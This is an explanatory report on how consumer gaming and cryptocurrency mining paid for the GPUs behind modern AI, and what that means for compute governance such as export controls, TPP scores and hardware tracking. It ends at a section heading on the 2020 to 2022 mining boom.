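# How consumer gaming markets built the AI compute base and what that means for compute governance

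## What GPUs do and what compute governance tries to control

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw the graphics in computer games. Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers began using them to train neural networks, the kind of software behind today's chatbots and image generators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI from that change.

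Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, sells GPUs in two main forms. A gaming card, such as the GeForce RTX 5090, is a GPU on a circuit board with its own memory and cooling, and anyone can buy one in a shop. A data center chip, such as the H100, goes into servers. For two decades, people who bought cards for games, and later for cryptocurrency mining, paid most of the cost of developing the chips first used to train modern AI.

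Governments now seek to monitor computing power, or compute, and sometimes to withhold it. Compute governance means observing, allocating or restricting AI development through the computing hardware it depends on. Most of its tools target data center chips, but millions of closely related chips are in homes, shops and second-hand markets.

### The same arithmetic

A game stores each object in a scene as a mesh of small triangles, and each corner of a triangle as three numbers giving its position. When the player turns, the chip has to recalculate the position of every corner. If a corner is at (2, 3, 1) and the player turns about 37 degrees, the chip finds the corner's new left-right position by multiplying three numbers by three others and adding the products: 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. It does the same for the other two coordinates, then for every other corner in view, and starts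 over for the next frame a sixtieth of a second later. Working out the colour of each pixel takes much more arithmetic of the same kind.

A neural network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Suppose a layer receives the inputs 2, 3 and 1, and one unit in it has the weights 0.8, 0 and 0.6. That unit computes 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, which is 2.2 again, and applies a small adjustment before passing the result on. Real layers have thousands of inputs and thousands of units, but the sum is the same sum. Mathematicians call the operation matrix multiplication. The core of AI computation reduces to it, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

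The calculations for the units in a neural network layer don't depend on one another, and neither do those for the corners of a triangle in 3D graphics. A GPU can therefore do many of them at once, using thousands of small cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers (an H100 has 14,592 or 16,896 of the main type, depending on the version). A central processing unit, the general-purpose chip in every computer, has far fewer cores and suits work whose steps depend on one another.

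The basic step in this work is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An ordinary GPU core does one per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single operation. Each first-version tensor core could do 64 multiply-accumulates per tick.

### Speed, memory and links

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.8 by 2. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip. The laws use both measures, which are easy to confuse.

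An H100 can perform about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which would take one H100 about 320 years at peak speed. Chips in real training runs operate well below that speed. At 30 percent of peak, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume for a cost estimate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 39 days.

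Memory capacity is how much data a chip can store for quick access. Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2023) lists 80 gigabytes. A 16-bit model weight takes two bytes, so 40 billion weights would fill that memory.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between that memory and the cores. The H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read its full 80 gigabytes once in about 24 thousandths of a second. A chatbot typically has to read most of its weights for every word or piece of a word it produces, so a chip with fast cores and slow memory spends much of its time idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the gap between core speed and memory widened in Nvidia's data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, as 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

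Interconnect is the link through which chips exchange data while working on one task. If a model is too big for one chip, two chips can each hold half, but they must then pass intermediate results back and forth throughout the work. According to Nvidia, the H100's dedicated link carries 900 gigabytes per second, while the fifth generation of the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer carries 128. Nvidia's switches can join up to 256 GPUs over the faster link.

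Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but people ask so many that inference takes up most AI compute overall. The difference matters for policy because a leading developer has to gather thousands of chips for a training run, while a copy of the finished model can run on comparatively few, almost anywhere.

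### One number for a chip

US export rules boil a chip's speed down to a single score, Total Processing Performance (TPP). The Commerce Department set out the formula in a rule of October 2023, available on GovInfo, the federal publications site:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects the industry's convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

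Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The rule counts only dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut, so the figure halves to 1,979 trillion. Datasheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which covers the 2 in the formula. Multiplying by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800.

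Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so raw speed depends heavily on which format the maker quotes. Multiplying speed by bit length offsets this. At 16 bits, the H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second, and 990 × 16 is again about 15,800. Where formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The main threshold in the 2023 rule was 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

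TPP measures theoretical peak performance, which real workloads seldom reach, and it does not cover memory or interconnect. Two chips with the same TPP can differ considerably in usefulness, which matters when the comparison includes gaming cards.

### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the fullest case for governing AI through compute. They first argue that compute is important to AI progress. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and capabilities had risen with it. They then ask which ingredients of AI a government could control. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are out. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.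 Talented people are hard to measure, and free societies rightly limit how far the state may direct them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one person is using its full capacity.

The group derives four properties of compute from this. Compute is *detectable* because frontier training takes thousands of chips in large buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, as a last resort by disconnecting it. It is *quantifiable* because chips can be counted and their specifications looked up. It also comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. The group rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates no other input "high" on any.

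Advanced chip production remains concentrated in a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, still makes nearly all advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the fast stacked memory that data center chips need.

Compute is harder to detect than it sounds, because detection depends more on the building than on the chips inside. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. At 10,000, a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one test they cite, software that identifies data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. At 1,000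 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites even of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge developments that could weaken their case. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability, and each dollar buys more compute every year. Decentralized training, in which machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet connections, could remove the need for a single large data center. They reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so the few developers at the frontier will stay within regulators' reach. This is a fair answer to concerns about frontier models, but a much weaker one to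 concerns about a fixed level of dangerous ability, which costs less to reach every year regardless of what the leading developers do.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware that lets a regulator monitor large developers could also let someone spy on individuals with legitimate uses.

Three tools put the idea to work:

- Export controls require a seller to obtain a government license before shipping chips above a set performance to certain countries or buyers. They presuppose that officials can spot chips diverted through third countries, an ability the controls do not themselves supply, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
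- Hardware tracking means keeping a record of where chips are and who holds them, ideally from the factory onward. Proposals range from a paper registry to chips that can prove their own location, which Reuel and colleagues count among the unsolved technical problems.
- Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model, or to its developer, once training has used more than a given number of FLOP, as with the EU's 10²⁵. Regulators depend on developers to report the figure, and Ansari finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking it.

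### Where gaming cards come in

Nvidia builds gaming cards and data center chips on shared designs. For example, the GeForce 30 series for gamers and the A100 for data centers both use its 2020 Ampere architecture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data center GPUs, and arguably better value.

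Two of the four properties carry over easily to gaming cards. Their specifications are published, so anyone can work out their TPP, and supply is concentrated, with Nvidia making over 80 percent of desktop GPU sales, compared with over 90 percent for data centers. Excludability is weaker because shops sell the cards to anyone, and Aarne and Petrie expect that recalling those already sold would be impractical. Detectability is weaker too, because a card in a home doesn't need a visible cooling tower. If a container holding 100 H100-equivalents can go unnoticed, so can a few dozen gaming cards in a back office.

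Most writers on compute governance leave consumer hardware out. Sastry and colleagues recommend this on principle, to protect privacy and ordinary commerce, and estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten also place consumer GPUs outside their scope, but warn that these cards are getting closer to supplying the relevant amounts of compute as hardware improves and training methods need less communication. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that a buyer trying to corner a large share of the supply would be conspicuous, which leaves a route by which malicious actors could get relatively small amounts of compute, enough to run or fine-tune a model (adjust a finished model with a little extra training).

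In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more concerned, writing that if people could pool gaming GPUs for a distributed training run, it would cause major problems for verifying an international agreement, and for privacy once governments tried to stop it. Cryptocurrency miners have already shown that strangers will pool hardware. Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any very large pool. Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralized training infeasible in 2024, but they knew of nothing fundamental that would prevent people from linking many gaming GPUs together, and they doubted that the loss of performance would deter a determined actor.

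The case for exempting gaming cards depends on how many capable cards are in private hands, how well they work together, and whether anyone would notice a person collecting them.

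## How game sales paid for general-purpose GPUs

A chip maker spends heavily before it sells any chips. Engineers work on the design for years, and programmers write the drivers that let other software use the chip. The factory also needs masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of circuitry onto silicon. These costs are fixed, which means they are the same for a thousand chips as for ten million. The total cost of silicon, memory, circuit boards and assembly rises with every card made.

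Cost per card = (fixed costs ÷ number of cards sold) + cost of making one card

Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and each card costs another $200 to make. If 20 million gamers buy the card, the design adds $25 to the cost of each one, for a total of $225. If only 100,000 researchers buy the same card, the design adds $5,000, for a total of $5,200.

If the researchers buy the same card as the gamers, the $500 million is spread over 20.1 million cards, or $24.88 each. Each researcher saves about $4,975, while each gamer saves only 12 cents and would hardly notice if the arrangement ended.

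The same arithmetic applies to features that only researchers want. If extra circuits add $3 to the price of every card, 20 million gamers pay $60 million for something most of them will never use. If only the researchers paid, the circuits would cost each of them $600. This is a subsidy only in a loose sense, since the gamers got the graphics they paid for, but the money did come from them.

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2017), its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows that most of the company's revenue came from consumers and that its products for gamers, designers, data centers and cars shared "a single underlying architecture". Nvidia spent $1.36 billion, $1.33 billion and $1.46 billion on research and development in the three fiscal years to January 2017, and had spent more than $13 billion since its founding in 1993. It also kept much of its stock half-finished so that it could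 turn the same parts into different processors as demand shifted.

### From triangles to CUDA

In 1999 Nvidia released the GeForce 256, which it marketed as the world's first GPU. Earlier consumer graphics cards mostly filled in pixels and left the geometry to the computer's main processor. The GeForce 256 also handled the geometry, including the multiplications and additions that move each corner of each triangle. Its arithmetic was hard-wired, so a game could choose among the effects built into the chip but could not add its own.

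Game developers wanted to create their own effects for water, skin and shadow. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let them write short programs, called shaders, which the chip ran on every corner of the shapes in a scene. Programs for individual pixels soon became just as flexible, and in 2002 the Radeon 9700, from Nvidia's Canadian rival ATI, ran them on floating-point numbers. Gamers paid for these chips to get better graphics, but a chip that runs short programs on many floating-point numbers at once has most of what a general-purpose parallel computer needs.

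Scientists who wanted to use graphics cards for their own calculations had to express their problems as graphics operations. To multiply two grids of numbers, a researcher loaded them onto the card as images and had it draw a rectangle. For each pixel, a shader fetched the relevant numbers from the two images, multiplied them, added up the products and returned the sum as a colour. The researcher then read the pixels back as numbers. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU Implementation of Neural Networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run a network that looked for text in images, and reported a 20-fold speedup. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, got a speedup of about three to four times on a GeForce 7800 Ultra. Few people had the patience for such work, which required expertise in both the science and the graphics.

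With CUDA, programmers could write code for Nvidia's GPUs in a version of the C language and no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 along with the GeForce 8800 and released it to the public in 2007. A CUDA programmer writes one function and tells the chip to run thousands of copies, or threads, each with its own number. In a neural network layer, thread 17 can fetch the weights of unit 17, compute that unit's sum and store the answer, while the other threads do the same for their own units. Threads in the same group can also share a small, fast memory, so they don't all have to fetch the same inputs from the card's main memory.

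These abilities required circuits and engineering time that did little for games, but Nvidia included CUDA support in every GeForce card from the 8800 series on. Nvidia could have spared gamers the expense by limiting CUDA to its Tesla cards for scientific computing, introduced in 2007, but then a student would have needed a grant to try it. Instead, anyone with a recent Nvidia gaming PC already owned the hardware.

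Few people used CUDA at first. In a shareholder letter in Nvidia's annual review (2023), Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and then its chief executive, recalled that CUDA took 12 years to reach 2 million developers and only two and a half more to gain the next 2 million. Huang describes a "virtuous cycle" in which useful applications attract buyers, whose purchases fund billions of dollars of research. That fits the later years better than the earlier ones, when there were few applications and games brought in the money anyway.

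### The experiments that changed researchers' minds

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford University trained deep belief networks, layered networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data, on a GeForce GTX 280 gaming card. The card trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as their program did on a dual-core central processor. A four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The card also ran sparse coding, a method that represents each input as a combination of a few learned patterns, 5 to 15 times as fast.

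These speedups depend heavily on what the card is compared with. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee and colleagues at Intel tested the same model of card, the GTX 280, against an Intel Core i7. With code carefully tuned for both chips, the GTX 280 averaged only 2.5 times the speed of the Core i7 across 14 types of calculation. Intel sold the competing processors and so had an interest in that result, but it was right that some of the famous speedups came from comparing good GPU code with mediocre processor code. Researchers without Intel's engineers to tune their code may still have seen speedups closer to the larger figures.

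In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier, Gambardella and Schmidhuber, working in Switzerland, tested neural networks on a standard handwriting recognition task. They also used a GTX 280, which ran the main training steps up to 40 times as fast as a central processor. Their best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, and it trained for almost five days on digits that the program kept stretching and tilting to create new examples. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record low at the time. The training method dated from the 1980s, but researchers could now run it on a large network for long enough to get this result.

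Recognising handwritten digits was a small problem, and many computer vision specialists doubted that the approach would work on ordinary photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, showed that it did in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Their network, now known as AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million labelled examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. In that year's ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per picture, the Toronto team's system missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

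Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network the group wanted, so they put half of the network on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The paper doesn't report how much faster the GPUs were than a central processor. By 2012 the group treated GPUs as the normal way to train a network of that size, and after their win much of the field did the same.

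### Nvidia's revenue by market

Nvidia's sales lagged well behind the research. In an annual report from about 2012, Nvidia mentioned data centers as a new growth opportunity, in the same sentence as processors for phones and tablets. Its total revenue in fiscal 2012 was about $4 billion, but at the time it broke down sales by product type, not by market. The breakdown by market starts in fiscal 2015, as does Our World in Data's series of Nvidia's disclosures.

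The table follows Nvidia's own reporting. Figures for several years come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*, the data service TickerGate's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown* and the filing text in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2023 roughly covers calendar year 2022.

| Period | Gaming ($ billion) | Data center ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Gaming share |
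|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2015 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 4.68 | 44% |
| Fiscal 2016 | 2.82 | 0.34 | 5.01 | 56% |
| Fiscal 2017 | 4.06 | 0.83 | 6.91 | 59% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 5.51 | 1.93 | 9.71 | 57% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 6.25 | 2.93 | 11.72 | 53% |
| Fiscal 2020 | 5.52 | 2.98 | 10.92 | 51% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 7.76 | 6.70 | 16.68 | 47% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 12.46 | 10.61 | 26.91 | 46% |
| **Fiscal 2023 (data center overtakes gaming)** | **9.07** | **15.01** | **26.97** | **34%** |
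| Fiscal 2024 | 10.45 | 47.53 | 60.92 | 17% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 11.35 | 115.19 | 130.50 | 9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 16.04 | 193.74 | 215.94 | 7% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | not reported | 75.25 | 81.62 | at most 7.8% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | not reported | 89.02 | 96.22 | at most 7.5% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | not reported | 107.6 | 115.8 | at most 7.1% |

Nvidia's data center revenue overtook its gaming revenue in fiscal 2023, rising 41 percent while gaming fell 27 percent and total revenue stayed flat. The chatbot boom had little to do with this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only two months before the fiscal year ended. The boom's effect appeared the following year, when data center revenue more than tripled.

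Gaming sales include chips for game consoles and an unknown number of cards that went to cryptocurrency miners. Data center sales, which were $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, include $31.4 billion from the networking equipment that connects the chips. Even without that equipment, data center sales that year were ten times gaming sales.

Nvidia no longer reports gaming separately. In May 2026, with its results for the April quarter, it reduced the markets it reports to two, Data Center and Edge Computing (Nvidia, 2026). Edge Computing combines PCs and game consoles with workstations, robotics, cars and equipment for mobile networks. In August, Andreadis (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that Nvidia's quarterly report didn't show how the gaming business was doing.

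The November results follow the same format. Edge Computing revenue was $8.2 billion, up 42 percent on the year before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Gaming is part of that figure, but the results don't give its share. Nvidia last reported gaming separately for the quarter to January 2026, when it brought in $3.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*. That was about 64 percent of what Nvidia now counts as Edge Computing. If the proportion was the same in the quarter to October, gaming brought in a little over $5 billion, or between 4 and 5 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

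### How much of the bill gamers paid

Nvidia's data center business could not have paid for the company's research alone in the years after AlexNet, when companies took up deep learning. From fiscal 2015 to 2017, data center revenue totalled about $1.5 billion, while research and development cost $4.15 billion. Data center sales would have covered just over a third of that budget even if the chips had cost nothing to make. This shortfall is better evidence that gamers paid for the research than gaming's large share of revenue is.

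Gaming sales alone could have covered Nvidia's research budget in fiscal 2017. Nvidia's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) gives a figure of 58.8 percent for the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. If gaming earned that average margin, its $4.1 billion of sales left about $2.4 billion, well above the year's research budget of $1.46 billion.

Gaming probably earned a somewhat lower profit margin than Nvidia's average. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Earnings for Q1 FY 2018* judged the data center business very likely one of the company's most profitable, and designers' workstation cards also sold at high margins. Intel agreed in 2011 to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion over six years for patent licenses, an average of $250 million a year that cost Nvidia almost nothing to earn. In fiscal 2015, gaming made up less than half of revenue. Much of the rest came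 from inexpensive graphics chips for ordinary PCs, whose buyers may never have played a game. Consumers as a whole paid most of the cost of developing general-purpose GPUs, and gamers were the largest group among them, with a growing share.

### AI hardware without gamers

In his letter, Huang calls gaming Nvidia's "technology driving force" and says researchers' discovery of GeForce cards ignited modern AI. In its annual report for fiscal 2023, excerpted on Hugging Face, Nvidia also traces its scientific and AI products to demand for 3D graphics and "the scale of the gaming market". This history flatters Nvidia, which sells graphics cards, and there were other ways to pay for a parallel chip.

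Governments were already buying fast computers for weather forecasting and weapons research. In early 2015, Nvidia listed among its achievements for fiscal 2015 that its Tesla platform would power the US Department of Energy's next generation of supercomputers. The department had awarded $325 million for two of these machines, Summit and Sierra, and Nvidia had to share the money with IBM and other suppliers. Nvidia's own research budget that year was four times as large. Supercomputing did pay for features that games had little use for, such as very precise arithmetic and fast links between chips, and those links later became essential for training large models. But it could not pay for the whole chip, as supercomputer builders had learned in the 1990s, when many of them gave up custom processors for ones that the PC market had already paid for.

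Game consoles were another source of parallel chips funded by gamers. Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, and IBM used a modified version in Roadrunner, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2008, Roadrunner became the first computer to sustain a quadrillion calculations per second. But consoles were poorly suited to experimentation, because Cell was notoriously hard to program and console makers decide what software their machines will run. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, then withdrew the option in 2010.

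AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, is a better test of how much Nvidia itself mattered. It sold gaming cards with comparable arithmetic performance, and Oh and Jung had run their neural network on an ATI card years before CUDA existed. If Nvidia had failed, gamers would still have paid for a chip that could train AlexNet. But AMD's software for general-purpose computing was less mature and for years supported fewer consumer cards. Game revenue funded the hardware at both companies, but only Nvidia spent enough of it on software to win over researchers.

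Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the best evidence that AI hardware could have come about without gamers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Jouppi and colleagues at Google, describes the chip's development and performance. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks behind it would double the computing its data centers had to supply. A team designed, built and installed a specialised chip in 15 months. On Google's own workloads, it ran neural networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the day. Search advertising paid for the whole project, which shows that a company with enough work for a chip can develop one without 20 million customers to share the cost.

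The timing weakens the argument, however. Google started developing the TPU after GPU experiments had shown that large neural networks were worth running, and the first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained. Researchers still trained them on other hardware, mostly GPUs.

Google had also trained a large network without GPUs. Le and colleagues, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. The network became famous for learning to recognise cats from unlabelled video frames. A year later Coates and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems*, trained a network of similar size in a few days on three machines with four gaming cards each, a set-up that an ordinary university department could afford, unlike Google's.

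AI probably would have developed without gamers, but large neural networks would most likely have arrived some years later, at companies rich enough to use a thousand machines or design their own chips. Universities would have gained access after that, on terms set by those companies. For compute governance, the main difference is that few AI-capable chips would have existed outside data centers, whereas gamers' spending put this hardware in private hands.

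### The subsidy reverses

Nvidia now relies on data center sales, rather than game sales, to fund its research. In the quarter to April 2026 it spent $6.3 billion on research and development, more than four times what it spent in all of fiscal 2017. Edge Computing, which includes gaming and all other business outside the data center, brought in $6.4 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 75 percent, that would have left about $4.8 billion, too little to cover the research. Nvidia's November 2026 results show that total operating expenses had reached $9.2 billion by the October quarter, $1 billion more than Edge Computing's revenue that quarter.

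Chip designs have also started moving from data centers to gaming. Programmable shaders began in gaming and were later used in science, but tensor cores started in a data center chip and reached gaming cards a year later, in 2018. Nvidia then had to find a use for them in games, so it introduced DLSS, which uses a neural network to fill in part of the picture so that the card has less to calculate. According to Huang's letter, the third version generated seven of every eight pixels in a scene, using a model Nvidia had trained on one of its own AI supercomputers.

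Nvidia's customers have changed as well. In its annual report for fiscal 2017, the company singled out only one customer by name: ASUSTeK, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and graphics cards, which accounted for 12 percent of revenue. In fiscal 2025, three direct customers each accounted for 11 or 12 percent, mostly through the division that sells data center equipment. In the October 2026 quarter, large cloud and consumer internet companies spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia, just over half its revenue. Its main buyers are now a handful of companies that a regulator could contact directly, rather than millions of gamers each spending a few hundred dollars.

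A strict limit on gaming cards in 2015 would have cut into the money that paid for AI chips, but in 2026 it would barely affect that funding. Limits on data center chips now threaten the larger source of funds, though Nvidia can absorb a good deal of lost revenue. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no data center compute revenue from China.

Gamers still benefit from sharing a design with richer customers, but now compete with those customers for parts. TSMC makes both Nvidia's current gaming cards and its data center chips on closely related production processes, so a silicon wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. Memory is even more constrained. Most AI chips use stacked memory and gaming cards use a different type, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the supply of both. Micron has said that stacked memory takes roughly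 three times as much wafer area as standard memory for the same capacity. Each gigabyte that goes into an AI chip can therefore displace several that might have gone into PCs.

In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory business, to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. Nvidia is reserving far more supply than consumer demand could justify. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and the new total is about 24 times its gaming revenue for all of fiscal 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists memory costs and supply requirements among the new questions facing the company's customers and investors.

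None of this has yet reduced Nvidia's gaming revenue, which rose 41 percent in fiscal 2026 to a record $16 billion. Edge Computing was still growing in October. But Nvidia doesn't publish how many cards it sells or their average price, so the growth could come from selling more cards, charging more for each one, or both.

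## How cryptocurrency mining added to demand

Nvidia's sales figures for gaming cards include some that were never used for games. Between 2017 and 2022, people bought millions of gaming cards to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum computer network, and ran them day and night in spare rooms and warehouses.

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments on many computers, which need a way to decide who adds the next batch of payments. Bitcoin uses a race, as Ethereum did until 2022. Each miner's computer combines the batch with a guessed number, scrambles the result with a fixed formula and checks whether the output falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than repeated guessing. The first miner to succeed receives new coins, and most miners join a pool that divides its winnings according to how many guesses each member made.

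### Why Ethereum miners wanted gaming cards

Bitcoin's formula takes only simple arithmetic on a small amount of data, so a manufacturer can fill a chip with copies of the circuit that does it and leave out everything else. These dedicated chips have displaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining since 2013 (Wilson 2022, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*).

Ethereum's designers chose a formula that would make specialised mining chips less worthwhile. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. Extra arithmetic circuits don't help much when the chip is waiting for memory, and a specialised machine would need the same expensive memory as a graphics card. Companies did eventually sell dedicated Ethereum miners, but they never drove out GPUs.

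An RTX 3080 gaming card can read 760 gigabytes per second from its memory. At 8,192 bytes per guess, that allows about 93 million guesses per second. Wilson's figure for the card is 97.9 million, slightly higher because miners often ran the memory above its rated speed. The RTX 3070 has 21 percent more cores than the cheaper RTX 3060 Ti but the same memory bandwidth, and it made only 3 percent more guesses.

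### The miner's calculation

A miner deciding whether to buy a card needs to know how soon it will pay for itself:

Daily profit = (coins earned per day × price of a coin) − electricity

Days to pay for the card = price of the card ÷ daily profit

On 2 September 2021, an RTX 3080 earned about 0.0031 ether a day from mining, worth $11.75. At its rated maximum of 320 watts, it would have used 7.7 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost 77 cents if electricity was 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That left a profit of $10.98 a day. At Nvidia's launch price of $699, a miner would have recovered the price of the card in 64 days. But shops had almost none, and new cards averaged $1,661 on the resale site StockX that summer. Recovering that price would have taken 151 days. Most of these figures come from Wilson.

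The payback time depends heavily on the price of ether. At $960, roughly the price in June 2022, the same 0.0031 coins would have earned $2.98 a day, and the $1,661 card would have taken more than two years to pay off after electricity costs. A miner who already owned the card would still have made money by running it as long as ether stayed above about $250. A fall in the price of ether can therefore cause demand for new cards to collapse long before miners stop using the cards they have.

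Miners also had a reason to buy cards quickly. Ethereum issued roughly the same number of new coins each day regardless of how many cards were mining, so each added card reduced the earnings from the rest.

Wilson used daily StockX prices from June to September 2021 to test whether the price of ether affected the price of graphics cards. A 1 percent rise in ether was associated with a 0.22 percent rise in the price of an RTX 3080 and a 0.19 percent rise for an RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that gave miners the most guesses per dollar. He found no significant link for the RTX 3070 or 3090, which suggests that other buyers were outbidding miners for those cards. Even for the 3080, ether accounted for only about 8 percent of the daily variation in price. The link had weakened by December, as Ethereum's planned end to mining drew closer.

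### The boom of 2017 and 2018

Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 by the end of the year, and passed $1,400 in January 2018. *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data* reports that miners bought more than 3 million graphics cards in 2017 for $776 million. The market research firm found that AMD gained the most and that gaming remained the main source of demand.

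Because Peddie's firm can't observe miners directly, it estimates their purchases by comparing the number of graphics cards shipped with the number of PCs. It assumes that a gamer's card usually goes into a new PC, while a mining farm buys cards on their own. If the long-term trend is 30 cards for every 100 PCs and manufacturers ship 50, the firm attributes the extra 20 to miners. This method doesn't count gamers who mine overnight, and it can count a surge in gamers upgrading old PCs as mining demand.

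RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, produced a much larger estimate than Peddie's, with miners bringing Nvidia alone $1.95 billion during the boom. Nvidia had attributed about $600 million to them. RBC's estimate runs into 2018 and Peddie's does not, but the extra months explain little of the difference between the two estimates, especially if AMD made most of the sales in 2017.

Miners also pushed up card prices for everyone else. CGW's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018) reports that Peddie's firm blamed slightly weak sales at the end of 2017 on a sharp rise in prices. The price of ether fell through 2018, and miners stopped buying while shops still had plenty of stock. In November Nvidia cut its revenue forecast and took a $57 million charge for older chips and components. Its shares lost 28.5 percent in two trading days.

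### The boom of 2020 to 2022

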